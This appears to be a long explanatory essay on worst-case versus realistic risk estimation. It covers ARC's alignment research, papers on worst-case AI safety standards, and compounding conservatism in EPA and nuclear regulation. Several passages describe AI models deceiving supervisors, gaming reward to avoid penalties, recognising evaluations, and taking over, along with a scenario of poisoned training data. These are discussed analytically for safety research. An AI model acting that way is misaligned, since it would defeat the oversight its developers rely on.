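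This argument is a prediction, so anyone making it must defend their view of how often training goes wrong. Counting possibilities is a poor defense when nobody picks among them at random. A reader commenting on Christiano's *My research methodology* points out that most possible bridge designs would collapse, yet a person could reliably win money by betting that newly finished bridges will stand. Another commenter replies that the bet relies on somebody knowing how to design a bridge that stays up, and that nobody can yet do the equivalent for advanced AI. The count of bad designs is weak evidence about bridges because engineers have better information, and it is stronger evidence about AI only to the extent that developers lack such information.

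*Success without dignity* suggests that training may favour good outcomes. After its initial training on large amounts of data, a model may already have a concept like "do what the supervisor is hoping I'll do". A fairly small amount of further training could then be enough to give the model that aim. The model may also have a concept like "fool the supervisor", but acting on it could be harder if the supervisor makes even basic checks.

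Evidence about trained models can move the estimate either way. Christiano thinks the last few years have made one failure look more likely, in which a model that developers penalize for bad behavior keeps seeking reward and just tries harder to avoid the penalty. Even so, he puts the chance that existing safety methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at only 20–30%, where breaking down means that developers can no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. If developers trained many models in different ways and nearly all of them kept to the intended aims in unfamiliar situations, the claim that most possibilities are bad would lose its support. Such results are harder to trust when models recognize that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

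A high estimate can also reflect a lack of analysis. Ben Garfinkel observes that people who study existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, tend to worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. He thinks that when someone first hears of a possibly huge threat, it is reasonable to start with a probability of disaster of around 10%. But a starting figure like this mostly reflects how little someone knows, so it is weak evidence that most outcomes are bad.

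### The hardest version of the problem

Cryptographers design for an eavesdropper who reads every message, because a solution to that problem also solves easier ones. Shlegeris sees the same reasoning in alignment research. Researchers look for methods that would work without any useful global coordination on AI, and in some projects they also assume they will have no tools for understanding a model's internals. They don't believe either assumption, but a method that doesn't need such tools will work whether or not those tools are developed.

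A pessimistic assumption can also make a problem easier to think about. To study the average case, a researcher needs to know how often each situation arises, and nobody knows that for future AI. A worst case, such as an eavesdropper who reads every message, is simple to describe without that information.

A solution designed for the worst case covers easier cases only for the kind of difficulty the researcher assumed. Encryption that defeats every eavesdropper does not stop a recipient from passing the message on. Similarly, a method that needs no global coordination may still depend on every developer choosing to use it. Researchers who insist on the hardest version of a problem may also overlook a simpler solution that would be good enough in practice.

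This reason would fail if someone proved that the assumption makes the problem impossible to solve, or found evidence that any method for the hard version costs so much that developers would refuse to use it.

### Effort where the outcome is in doubt

Shlegeris also gives an argument about where work has the most effect. Suppose the chance of avoiding disaster is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where x is the amount by which progress on alignment exceeds the difficulty of the problem. The graph of p is a logistic curve, an S-shape that is nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is the gain in p per unit of progress. The slope is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. The same small amount of work therefore does about 25 times as much good when the odds are even as when success or failure is almost certain.

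Even optimists have a reason to work on scenarios worse than they expect. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that the problem is easy, in which case success is 99% likely, and a 10% chance that it is hard, in which case success is 50% likely. Work that helps only in the easy case raises the overall chance of success at a rate of 0.9 × 0.0099, or about 0.9 percentage points per unit of progress. Work that helps only in the hard case raises it at a rate of 0.1 × 0.25, or 2.5 points. The researcher should therefore work on the hard case, even though the problem is probably easy. Work on the easy case is the better choice only if the chance of the hard case is below about 3.8%.

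The argument supports focusing on scenarios where the outcome is in doubt, which are often not the worst ones. As Shlegeris notes, people who think disaster is more likely than not should concentrate on scenarios that are better than they expect. The formula also gives little weight to a scenario in which success has a 1% chance, whatever someone's outlook.

The calculation leaves out how many other people are working on each scenario. If nearly everyone has chosen the even-odds scenarios, one more researcher may achieve more in a neglected one. The choice of scenario matters less for work that helps in all of them, such as training new researchers.

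The result also depends on the shape of the curve. In Gan's model of computing power, a little extra safety knowledge has the most effect when the probability of catastrophe is 63%, and more than four times as much effect at 99% as at 1%. A pessimist using that model would have more reason to work on nearly hopeless cases. There is no record of past attempts to align superhuman AI, so past results can't show which curve is closer to the truth.

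### Many small dangers

Shlegeris doesn't think it very likely that a terrorist will join the team that labels an AI's training data and poison the data. But he thinks there are probably 100 scenarios about as plausible, and that preventing them is worth some people's time. He gives no probabilities, but if each scenario had a 1% chance of happening and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Someone who ignored all of them because each was unlikely would then probably suffer at least one.

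The total depends heavily on the chance given to each danger. It falls to 9.5% if each has a 0.1% chance, and to 1% if each has a 0.01% chance. It also depends on whether the dangers are independent. If all 100 have the same cause, such as one company's poor security, they may happen together or not at all, and the total is only 1%. Records of incidents and near misses could defeat this argument by showing that the individual chances are much lower than people guessed, or that most of the dangers have a common cause that one measure could remove.

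Fixing one danger helps less than it seems to when the others remain. Removing one of the 100 lowers the total risk from 63.4% to 63.0%, and removing 50 lowers it to 39.5%. A developer who cannot fix most of the dangers may do better with a protection that works against many at once, such as a reliable way to shut the system down.

Shlegeris adds Ryan Greenblatt's point that people are generally too optimistic about their plans. This planning fallacy is a reason to correct a best estimate. If projects of some kind usually take twice as long as planned, a manager should double the schedule, but that record wouldn't justify assuming that the project will never end.

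### Christiano's search for failure stories

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. ARC had a reputation for being unusually theoretical and abstract, according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account. Its early method reflects the argument for solving the hardest version of the problem.

In 2021 Christiano wanted to rule out "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He alternated between proposing a training algorithm and looking for any plausible story in which the algorithm led to that outcome. He also rejected uncompetitive algorithms, which excluded safe but useless answers such as building nothing. When he couldn't find a failure story, he added detail to the algorithm, because flaws are easier to find in a concrete proposal.

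Christiano also checked whether the stories were plausible. In one, an AI learned to predict events by simulating the world atom by atom. He realised that this was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But the algorithm faced the same difficulty when he gave the AI a less detailed model of the world that was still unfamiliar to humans. He judged that something like this could really happen, and went back to improving the algorithm.

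Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. Ruling out every such story is a much higher bar than working well in practice, but he thought aiming for it could make research faster in some ways. It is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it will behave. Researchers can also reason about simple or extreme examples, since the algorithm has to work in those cases too. And a method that has survived a very wide range of stories has a good chance of working even if its inventors guessed wrong about what future AI would look like. If no strategy could be found, Christiano hoped at least to identify simple situations in which misalignment seemed inevitable.

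Christiano still expected applied work to end up orders of magnitude larger than the theory, even if the theory succeeded. A scheme's practicality might depend on whether the safe version of a system costs 1.01 times as much as the unsafe version or 101 times as much, which researchers would have to measure. Experiments could also reveal failures that nobody had imagined. He wanted theory and applied work to proceed in parallel, partly because he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming.

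The method depends heavily on which stories count as plausible. A theorist who says that an algorithm is slow on some network can write down the network, but nobody can completely specify a story about the world. Researchers who dismiss strange stories too quickly are no longer studying the worst case, but every algorithm will fail if they accept any story at all. Christiano acknowledged the difference but thought that it was usually one of degree. Early cryptographers also told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret, and gradually replaced them with exact definitions.

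Another drawback, according to the Alignment Research Center, is that the worst-case approach may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. A method that would work well on every model anyone ever trains could still fail the test because of a hypothetical one.

### ARC's programme by 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now puts most of its effort into estimating how often a model fails. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes ARC's shift to the more specific goal of understanding a neural network's outputs better than random sampling does. Researchers sample by running the network on many inputs and averaging the results. A thousand samples will usually miss a failure that happens once in a million runs. ARC wants to estimate the rate of such failures from the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

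Its central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. In its average-case form, the principle is that for every type of network, some method of this kind does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type.

That is a weaker demand than success in the worst case. ARC accepts that reading a finished network could be hopeless in the worst case, because most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing more than running it would. ARC hopes to avoid this by studying how structure forms during training. It would then treat an unusual network as a typical member of some more specific group, which turns a worst-case problem into an average-case one.

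ARC still makes a pessimistic assumption about the network itself. Its researchers refuse to assume that the network's unseen behavior resembles what they have seen, because training has shaped the network to look good to people and possibly to fool them. But they are willing to use samples to learn how often users ask for homework help, because nothing has optimized the outside world to look good to researchers. This follows the distinction in Shlegeris's list between cases where something selects against people and cases where nothing does.

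The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes methods for estimating the average output of a simple type of network with random weights, without running the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the best methods beat sampling across a wide range of amounts of computation, and in some cases they matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was greater for rare events. With about as much computation as N samples would take, the estimate was sometimes within 30% of the right answer for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N. For a million samples, that would be a probability of one in 100 million.

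The method relies on these networks being untrained. In a trained network, patterns that the method ignores can become much more important. ARC is trying to extend the method, but its researchers do not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of the kind of structure they would need to describe. The result supports the idea that estimates from weights can beat sampling, but leaves open whether anyone can make such estimates for a model in actual use.

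Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. His 2021 estimate of 25–50% was for finding a strategy that looked sound on paper, with no deadline, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

He now describes the work as a backup plan in case existing approaches all fail together, which could happen, for example, if highly capable models end up pursuing reward however developers train them. He thinks existing methods probably won't break down, but he wants a backup because he estimates a 20–30% chance that they will. He expects ARC's next few years of work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to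 12 months.

### Papers that require a worst-case standard

Two recent papers argue that advanced AI needs a worst-case standard of safety, but they draw very different conclusions. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) counts a system as safe only if it has been proved not to cause catastrophic harm on any possible input. Yao argues that as AI becomes more powerful, society will tolerate less risk and safety will become harder to prove. An AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second and one catastrophic error per billion decisions would fail about every 11.6 days.

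Yao shows that deciding whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. Roughly, one harmful example is enough to show that a system is unsafe, but no known method can quickly confirm safety for every possible system. Developers only need to check their own systems, though, and they can choose designs that make checking easier. One of Yao's recommendations allows for this, which is to limit systems to a level of capability at which verification remains feasible.

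Yao extends the result to systems with a small permitted error rate, but only if that rate is below the smallest non-zero rate the system could have. If inputs are 100 bits long and all count equally, the smallest possible non-zero rate is 1 in 2^100, or about one in 10^30. A limit below that permits no errors, so it still requires perfection. Yao expects society to demand a rate of one in a billion, which is far looser. The gap grows as inputs get longer, so this theorem doesn't show that checking a powerful system to one in a billion is intractable.

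Another of Yao's results is based on counting possible behaviors. If a system could behave in N different ways and only one is safe, then 1/N of the behaviors are safe. This argument has the same weakness as counting bridge designs, and it also assumes there is only one safe way to behave. In Yao's own simulation of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard below the chosen limit of 1%, although the policies were not selected for safety.

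Yao anticipates the objection that worst cases seldom occur in practice, and replies that a capable system with misaligned aims will seek out the rare cases in which safeguards fail, and that nobody could reverse an existential failure. The first point is Shlegeris's argument about search, and it applies only if the system is misaligned. A developer trying to find out whether a system is misaligned can't start by assuming that it is, but can reasonably prepare for that possibility. The second point is sound, but an expected-loss calculation can account for irreversibility.

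Navaie (2026) makes a more modest demand in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Ordinary AI research reports average performance, but Navaie argues that safety research must put limits on the worst outcomes, because a good average can hide rare, severe failures. If a system passes 99.9% of a test, the 0.1% it failed is more informative. Navaie also argues that researchers should examine every safety claim as though it were false.

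Navaie asks for more stringent evidence as the possible failure becomes more severe and harder to reverse, without setting a numerical target. Aviation regulators can aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but AI lacks the failure statistics, well-defined failures and stable conditions that would make such a number meaningful. Navaie's principle is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. A developer deciding whether to install the 20-unit safeguard would still need to compare the probability of danger with the 4% threshold.

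Navaie also accepts that no finite set of tests can fully establish the safety of a general-purpose AI system. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles that would make research claims easier for outsiders to check. The code would not certify any system as safe. Navaie compares it to clinical trial standards, which make claims about treatments more reliable without covering every kind of patient.

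In a pilot study, Navaie looked for signs of such practices in ten alignment papers. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, nine discussed their remaining risks or uncertainty, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. One person read all ten, so these proportions are very uncertain. Still, finding no independent checks in the sample would be surprising if they were common in the field.

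### Impossible and trivial standards

Suppose a forecaster predicts heads or tails for each coin in a series, and an opponent sets each coin to the opposite side after seeing the prediction. No forecasting method can meet a standard that requires accuracy in the worst case, and a standard that requires only the best achievable worst-case result is trivial because every method gets every prediction wrong. Similarly, no machine learning method can guarantee good results if the data could be anything at all.

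A worst-case standard can become useful again if it compares a method with what was achievable, as minimax regret does. If the opponent has to set each coin before seeing the prediction, a forecaster who uses some randomness can do nearly as well as the best of several advisers over a long series, however the coins fall. The forecaster may still be wrong half the time if none of the advisers is any good. Low regret therefore does not guarantee safety, as in Gan's most dangerous case.

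Researchers can also assume the worst about one part of a problem and use evidence for the rest, as ARC does when it assumes the worst about the network but samples the outside world. They then have to justify their choice of part. Cryptographers can point to real eavesdroppers, but AI researchers need evidence or arguments about how training shapes a model.

A standard can also consider extreme outcomes without demanding certainty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, says in *AGI Ruin* that he is not asking for perfect alignment and would accept any strategy that gave "a significant chance of there being any survivors". He also says he is not arguing that anything is impossible in principle. A proof that perfect safety is unattainable would therefore not affect his request. But to show that a strategy met this standard, someone would have to estimate the probability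 that people survive.

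## How cautious assumptions add up

Analysts can't look up a probability like that, so they have to build it from smaller estimates, as they do in most risk calculations. For example, to estimate the yearly damage from criminals who use an AI model, an analyst might multiply the number of criminals by the number of attempts each makes per year and the average loss per attempt. If the analyst picks a cautious value for each quantity, the result can be far more cautious than any of those values, an effect called compounding.

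### Three cautious factors

Suppose the analyst's middle estimates are 10 criminals a year, 2 attempts each and a loss of 0.05 units per attempt, which multiply to 1 unit a year. Each quantity follows a lognormal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve) with a log standard deviation of 1, so the true value has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 2.7 of the middle estimate. The three quantities are independent, so learning one gives no information about the others.

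To be careful, the analyst sets each quantity at its 95th percentile, the value it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. Here that is e^1.645, or 5.18, times the middle estimate. The product is 5.18³, or 139 units.

The true 95th percentile of the yearly damage is much lower, because three independent quantities are rarely all high at once. Multiplying quantities adds their logarithms, and the sum of three independent logarithms has a standard deviation of √3, not 3. The 95th percentile of the total is therefore e^(1.645 × √3), or 17.3 units. The analyst's figure is 8 times as high and lies near the 99.8th percentile. The analyst meant to accept a one-in-20 chance of higher damage, but the chance is actually about one in 460.

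Suppose a safeguard costing 20 units a year would prevent all of this damage. The average damage, which an expected-loss calculation would use, is only 4.5 units, and the safeguard isn't worth its cost even at the true 95th percentile. An estimated loss of 139 units would make it look like a bargain.

The gap grows quickly as the analyst adds factors of the same kind.

| Factors, each at its 95th percentile | Product | True 95th percentile | Overestimate | Percentile of the product |
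|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 5.2 | none | 95th |
| 2 | 27 | 10 | 2.6 times | 99th |
| 3 | 139 | 17 | 8 times | 99.8th |
| 5 | 3,730 | 40 | 94 times | 99.99th |

The size of the overestimate also depends on how uncertain the factors are. With a log standard deviation of 0.1, the product of three cautious factors is only 23% above the true 95th percentile. With a log standard deviation of 2, it is 65 times the true 95th percentile. The percentile in the last column is the same in both cases, as long as all the factors are equally uncertain. If one factor is much more uncertain than the rest, it accounts for most of the total uncertainty, and the percentile stays closer to the 95th.

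*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) also calls the effect "creeping safety". *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) measures it as both a ratio and a percentile in five published simulations. The compounding was dramatic in some cases and less noticeable in others, so the analyst has to calculate it to find out how much it matters.

Compounding also depends on the three quantities being independent. If they always rose and fell together, they would all reach their 95th percentiles at the same time, and 139 units would be the true 95th percentile of the total. Something close to this could happen if one new model attracted more criminals, led each to try more often and made each attempt more damaging.

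### Wrong rankings

Cautious assumptions can make the smaller of two dangers look larger if they exaggerate one more than the other. *The Perils of Prudence*, a 1986 critique of American health regulation by Nichols and Zeckhauser, gives an example. Substance A carries twice the cancer risk of substance B, but assessors overestimate A by a factor of 2 and B by a factor of 10. B then appears two and a half times as dangerous as A. If the two are competing pesticides and a regulator bans B, farmers will use more of A and the total risk will rise.

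Applying the same rule to every danger doesn't prevent this. Suppose an analyst takes the loss from one danger from a single uncertain record but estimates the loss from another by multiplying three uncertain quantities. If every quantity has a log standard deviation of 1 and is set at its 95th percentile, the first estimate is about 3 times the average loss and the second is about 31 times. If the two dangers had the same average loss, the second would seem ten times worse only because its estimate took more steps to calculate.

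The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a rule of this kind for animal tests: it used the result from the most sensitive species. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that the more species scientists test, the more this rule exaggerates the risk. It also discourages research, because a company that pays for another test can only raise the official risk estimate for its product or leave it unchanged.

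Caution can be uneven across whole fields as well. In 1985 the EPA tightened its limit on lead in petrol. It expected the change to bring 150,000 children's blood lead below potentially hazardous levels, and possibly to prevent 5,000 deaths a year from heart and circulatory disease among middle-aged men. Critics objected that refiners would replace the lead with more benzene, which causes cancer. The agency had estimated the benzene risk from workers who breathed several hundred parts per million, assuming that the risk fell in a straight line down to the few parts per billion in ordinary air. For lead, it counted only effects that studies had found at or near everyday levels. Its estimate of deaths covered only white men aged 40 to 59, because the best data were about them.

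Comparing the two estimates could have led the agency to keep a large danger to avoid a small one. The agency avoided this mistake partly because even the exaggerated benzene estimate came to fewer than four cancer cases a year from service stations. Further analysis suggested that removing lead would reduce benzene emissions overall, because leaded petrol was ruining the catalytic converters that clean exhaust gases. Nichols and Zeckhauser regard the outcome as lucky, since a narrower gap between the two dangers could easily have led to the wrong decision.

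### The dispute over cancer estimates

Nichols and Zeckhauser mainly criticised how the EPA estimated cancer risks. The agency aimed for a "plausible upper bound", a figure the true risk would almost certainly not exceed, and it often chose the more pessimistic option at each step. When estimating emissions, it often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. When estimating exposure, it sometimes used a hypothetical person who spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. To convert mouse doses into human doses, it scaled by body surface area instead of weight, which multiplied the estimated risk by about 13. Its straight-line method for estimating the effect of low doses often produced risk estimates hundreds or thousands of times higher than other methods did from the same data.

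Each cautious assumption can be defended separately. But if a risk is the product of five independent factors and an assessor sets each at twice its expected value, the result is 32 times the expected risk. In one study of a dry-cleaning fluid, experts tried two values for each of three assumptions, and the highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. Nobody knew which combination was right, but standard procedure would have selected the one that gave the highest estimate.

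Under Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic-waste sites, the EPA had decided that no more than 5–10% of the people exposed should face a cancer risk above its target after a cleanup. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, argue that the agency's own guidance combined so many cautious values that it required much more cleanup than this goal did. Someone who wants strict protection can accept that criticism, because the guidance made the policy stricter without anyone deciding to do so.

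*Conservative Versus Mean Risk Assessments* (Viscusi, 1997) reports that, across 141 sites, the EPA's cautious values gave risk estimates 27 times higher than average values did. With average values, cleanup would have become optional for the agency at more than 40% of the sites that required it. The analysis replaced only the values for chemical concentration, length of exposure and amount swallowed, so replacing other cautious values might have widened the gap.

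Critics of the EPA had sometimes exaggerated compounding, though. In *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?*, a 1989 reply, Finkel attacks a popular shortcut. If each of five inputs has a 5% chance of being too low, the shortcut puts the chance that the result is too low at 0.05⁵, or about one in 3 million. But that counts only the cases in which all five inputs are too low. One input that is much too low can outweigh four that are too high. For five equally uncertain lognormal factors, the correct chance is about one in 8,500. The result is still very cautious, but its chance of being too low is nearly 400 times what the critics claimed.

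Finkel also argues that many supposedly cautious steps were not cautious. When scientists applied the straight-line method only to high-dose tests of vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, it gave a risk nine times too low. This happened because the body's ability to turn the chemical into its harmful form levels off at high doses. Assessors usually added the risks from different substances, yet asbestos workers who smoked had more than three times the cancer rate that adding the two risks would predict. Assessors also left out some exposures, such as fumes from contaminated water in a hot shower, and treated everyone as equally susceptible to cancer. Finkel's preliminary study suggested that 5% of people might be about 25 times as susceptible as the average person.

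Evidence from 23 substances supports Finkel on one step, estimating a chemical's potency from animal tests. Allen, Crump and Shipp compared risk estimates from these tests with data from people and found that the two were similar on average, with large errors in both directions. The sample may favour the animal tests, because it left out chemicals that cause tumours in rodents but have no known effect on people. The comparison also covered only potency, while the Superfund analysis changed only the estimates of people's exposure. The agency could therefore have been roughly right about potency and far too cautious about exposure.

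Cautious figures can also have the practical advantage of being more stable when data are sparse. Finkel takes an example from one of the critics, in which laboratories in New York and San Francisco run the same experiment on mice and their results differ by a single tumour. The best-fitting estimates differ by a factor of 174, but the upper bounds differ by only 25%. An agency that used the best-fitting estimate could therefore reverse its decision because of one tumour.

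### Averages and upper bounds

Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted policy makers to use the expected value, which is the average of the possible risks, weighted by probability. Suppose scientists give a 90% chance that a chemical's cancer risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000. The expected value is about 2 in 100,000, nearly twice the most likely figure but about a fifth of the cautious one.

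They illustrate the cost of using the cautious figure with a choice between two other chemicals. One has a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 for each year of exposure. The other has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. Someone who compares upper bounds will choose the first chemical, although the second is half as likely to give them cancer. (Its overall risk is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000.)

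Finkel replies that a 50% chance of winning a loaf of bread isn't the same as half a loaf. If one theory predicts that a chemical is harmless below some threshold dose and another predicts no threshold, averaging the two describes a chemical that cannot exist. The objection is good if the average is meant to describe the chemical. But a person choosing between the two chemicals needs to know the probability of getting cancer, which is exactly what the average gives. Finkel's more serious objection is that if an agency averages whatever theories are in circulation, a company has an incentive to promote a new theory that its product is harmless. Doing so lowers the official risk, and the agency has to spend time refuting the theory.

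The average can also be higher than a cautious figure. Finkel considers three factors, each of which could plausibly be 100 times higher or lower than its middle estimate. The average of their product is about four times its 95th percentile, because a few enormous values pull the average up. In the criminals example, the average is well below the 95th percentile. With three equally uncertain factors, the average exceeds the 95th percentile once each factor has a log standard deviation above about 1.9. Replacing upper bounds with averages may therefore lead to a stricter policy when the uncertainty is very large.

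Estimates of what a precaution will cost may also be exaggerated. Finkel reports that a 1974 industry study predicted that a proposed limit on vinyl chloride in workplaces would force plastics makers to raise prices by about 80%. A year later, the main producers expected rises of about 5%. A regulator who corrects only the risk estimates might therefore be too quick to judge a precaution over-conservative.

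In 1994 the National Research Council, which advises the American government, published a report on risk assessment with appendices arguing both sides of how cautious default assumptions should be. Finkel (1994), in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, argues that the EPA's standard assumptions should be both scientifically plausible and cautious. The National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment* argues instead for using the best available science and central estimates.

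The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Finkel accepts that uneven caution can misrank dangers, and both sides want analysts to report the whole range of possible risks with their probabilities. Nichols and Zeckhauser also accept that people may want extra protection, and compare it to insurance. A homeowner may pay $200 to insure against an expected loss of $100 without assuming that the house will burn down. Similarly, if society especially fears cancer, officials can give more weight to preventing a cancer death without changing the estimated number of deaths. Everybody can then see how much extra weight officials have given it.

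### Pessimistic models of reactor cooling

US nuclear regulators had already made a change like this to one important safety calculation. If a large pipe bursts in a water-cooled reactor, the chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel. Emergency systems must deliver water before the metal tubes around the fuel, called the cladding, overheat and break up. In 1974, after long public hearings, the Atomic Energy Commission required that in such an accident the cladding stay below 2,200°F (1,204°C) and steam oxidise no more than 17% of its thickness.

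Plant owners had to show by calculation that their reactors would stay within these limits. Appendix K of the regulations told them which pessimistic assumptions to use:

- The reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power when the pipe burst.
- Decay heat was 20% higher than in the draft industry standard of the time.
- Once part of the fuel had dried out, it could not return to the most effective kind of boiling while the reactor was still losing pressure, even if the calculated conditions seemed to allow it.
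- In pressurised-water reactors, emergency water that arrived while steam was still rushing out of the broken pipe did nothing to refill the reactor.

These assumptions made sense when engineers knew little about how water and steam would behave in such an accident. Over the next decade or so, experiments filled many of the gaps. The Loss-of-Fluid Test facility in Idaho was a small working reactor built to study these accidents. In its large-break tests, which began in late 1978, parts of the fuel cooled early, while the reactor was still losing pressure, and the cladding stayed well below the limit. Researchers in the United States, Japan and West Germany used large test rigs to study how water refilled a reactor and covered the fuel again. Better measurements of decay heat led to a new standard in 1979, with an uncertainty of a few percent in place of the 20% margin.

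In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor regulation, allowed owners to use realistic models instead. Owners who do so must estimate the uncertainty in the result and show a high probability that the reactor will stay within the limits. Under the Commission's guidance, 95% is high enough. The 95% applies to the calculated result and not to each input, so the caution doesn't compound.

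Some owners now meet this requirement with 59 simulations. A computer draws every uncertain input at random for each run, and the engineers take the highest temperature from all the runs. The chance that all 59 results fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the highest result is at or above the 95th percentile, however many inputs the model has. This confidence level accounts only for the uncertainties they put into the model.

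Realistic calculations typically gave peak temperatures several hundred degrees Fahrenheit below those from Appendix K. Where the old calculation had limited a plant's output, its owner could use the difference to raise power or arrange the fuel more economically. In 2000 the Commission also relaxed the assumption of 102% power for owners who could show that they measured power more accurately. Plants with better flow meters have since raised their output by up to almost 2%.

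In 1988, regulators replaced pessimistic assumptions with estimates for the physical processes that experiments had measured, but kept a worst-case assumption about which accident to prepare for. Owners still have to consider a complete break of the largest pipe together with the failure of one piece of safety equipment. The temperature and oxidation limits did not change, and owners may still use Appendix K.

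The old limits were not always cautious either. In the 2000s, tests at Argonne National Laboratory showed that the cladding of heavily used fuel can become brittle before steam has oxidised 17% of it, because the metal absorbs hydrogen during use. This resembles Finkel's point about cancer estimates. A set of rules can have large margins in some places and margins that are too small in others, and the large ones do not necessarily make up for the small ones.

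Over-conservatism is still relatively common in nuclear safety, according to the British Nuclear Institute's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The guide's warning signs of over-conservatism include a safety case that is unexpectedly large and expensive, or one that documents many shortfalls at a plant when a similar plant elsewhere has few or none.

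### The price of robustness

*The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) gives a method for calculating how much protection a plan needs when many uncertain quantities add up. Suppose a project has 100 parts. Each is expected to cost 10 units but could cost up to 2 units more or less. The deviations are independent, and an overrun of any size is as likely as an equal saving. A planner who assumes the worst about every part needs a reserve of 200 units.

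Bertsimas and Sim let the planner choose a number, Γ, and protect the plan against the largest possible deviations in any Γ of the parts. With Γ = 30, the reserve is 60 units. More than 30 parts will probably differ from their expected costs, but many of the differences will be savings that offset the overruns. For n parts, the chance that the costs exceed the reserve is at most

exp(−Γ²/2n).

With Γ = 30 and n = 100, this is e^(−4.5), or about 1.1%. The planner gives up complete certainty and cuts the reserve by 70%.

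The 1.1% is an upper limit that holds for every symmetric distribution, so the real chance is often much lower. For example, if each part costs either 8 or 12 with equal probability, the costs exceed the reserve only about 0.09% of the time. The saving grows with the number of parts. To keep the limit at 1.1%, the planner must protect against 3% of the parts if there are 10,000, but against all of them if there are only nine. The method therefore saves little in a calculation with three or four uncertain quantities.

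The bound fails if an adversary can choose the deviations. A contractor who controls all 100 prices and wants to break the budget will raise every one of them, for a total overrun of 200 units. Raising only 30 prices as far as possible is enough to use up the whole 60-unit reserve. The other 70 parts are still random and are about as likely to cost more in total than expected as less, so the project goes over budget about half the time, compared with less than 1.1% of the time when all the prices vary by chance.

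A common cause can do just as much damage without anyone intending it. If one shortage makes all 100 parts cost 12, and without it they all cost 8, the overruns and savings no longer cancel. A planner should therefore ask what could move many of the quantities in the same direction before relying on the smaller reserve. For AI, the cause could be a person looking for weaknesses, a misaligned model selecting harmful plans, or something as ordinary as a fault in software that several safeguards share. If such a cause could realistically affect some of the quantities, the planner can assume the worst about those and use the bound for the rest.

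### Margins and estimates in AI risk models

Several papers from 2025 apply these methods to AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out that AI companies' safety policies usually set limits on a model's capabilities, which contribute to risk but do not measure it. To estimate the risk from cyberattacks, they combine the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They first estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then judge how a model with a given test score would change them. This change is the model's uplift, meaning how much it improves people's ability to do a harmful task.

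For each quantity, the experts give a most likely value and a range. A computer then draws a random value for every quantity, calculates the damage and repeats this many times. The result is the probability that damage in a year will exceed a given amount. In the criminals example, this method would show that about one run in 20 exceeded 17 units, and the figure of 139 would not appear. A cautious regulator could then set a low limit on the probability of serious damage without changing the inputs.

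The method still depends on the experts' estimates. If the inputs are poor, the simulation will give precise but unreliable results. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is very little data on actual harm from AI, so they cannot easily check their models against events. They also explore using language models as additional estimators, after comparing them with human experts.

Simulations can also be too optimistic if analysts wrongly treat the quantities as independent. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook how one event affects the probability of another. If the three quantities in the criminals example always moved together, a simulation that drew them separately would put the 95th percentile at 17 units instead of 139. Stacking cautious values would happen to give the right answer in that case.

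A related problem affects safety cases for AI. Murray and colleagues note that high confidence in the main conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every claim that supports it. If an argument needs ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. To reach 95% overall, each claim would need a probability of about 99.5%. A system can be safe even if one argument for its safety fails, but a developer who is fairly sure of each step may have much less reason to be confident in the conclusion than they realise.

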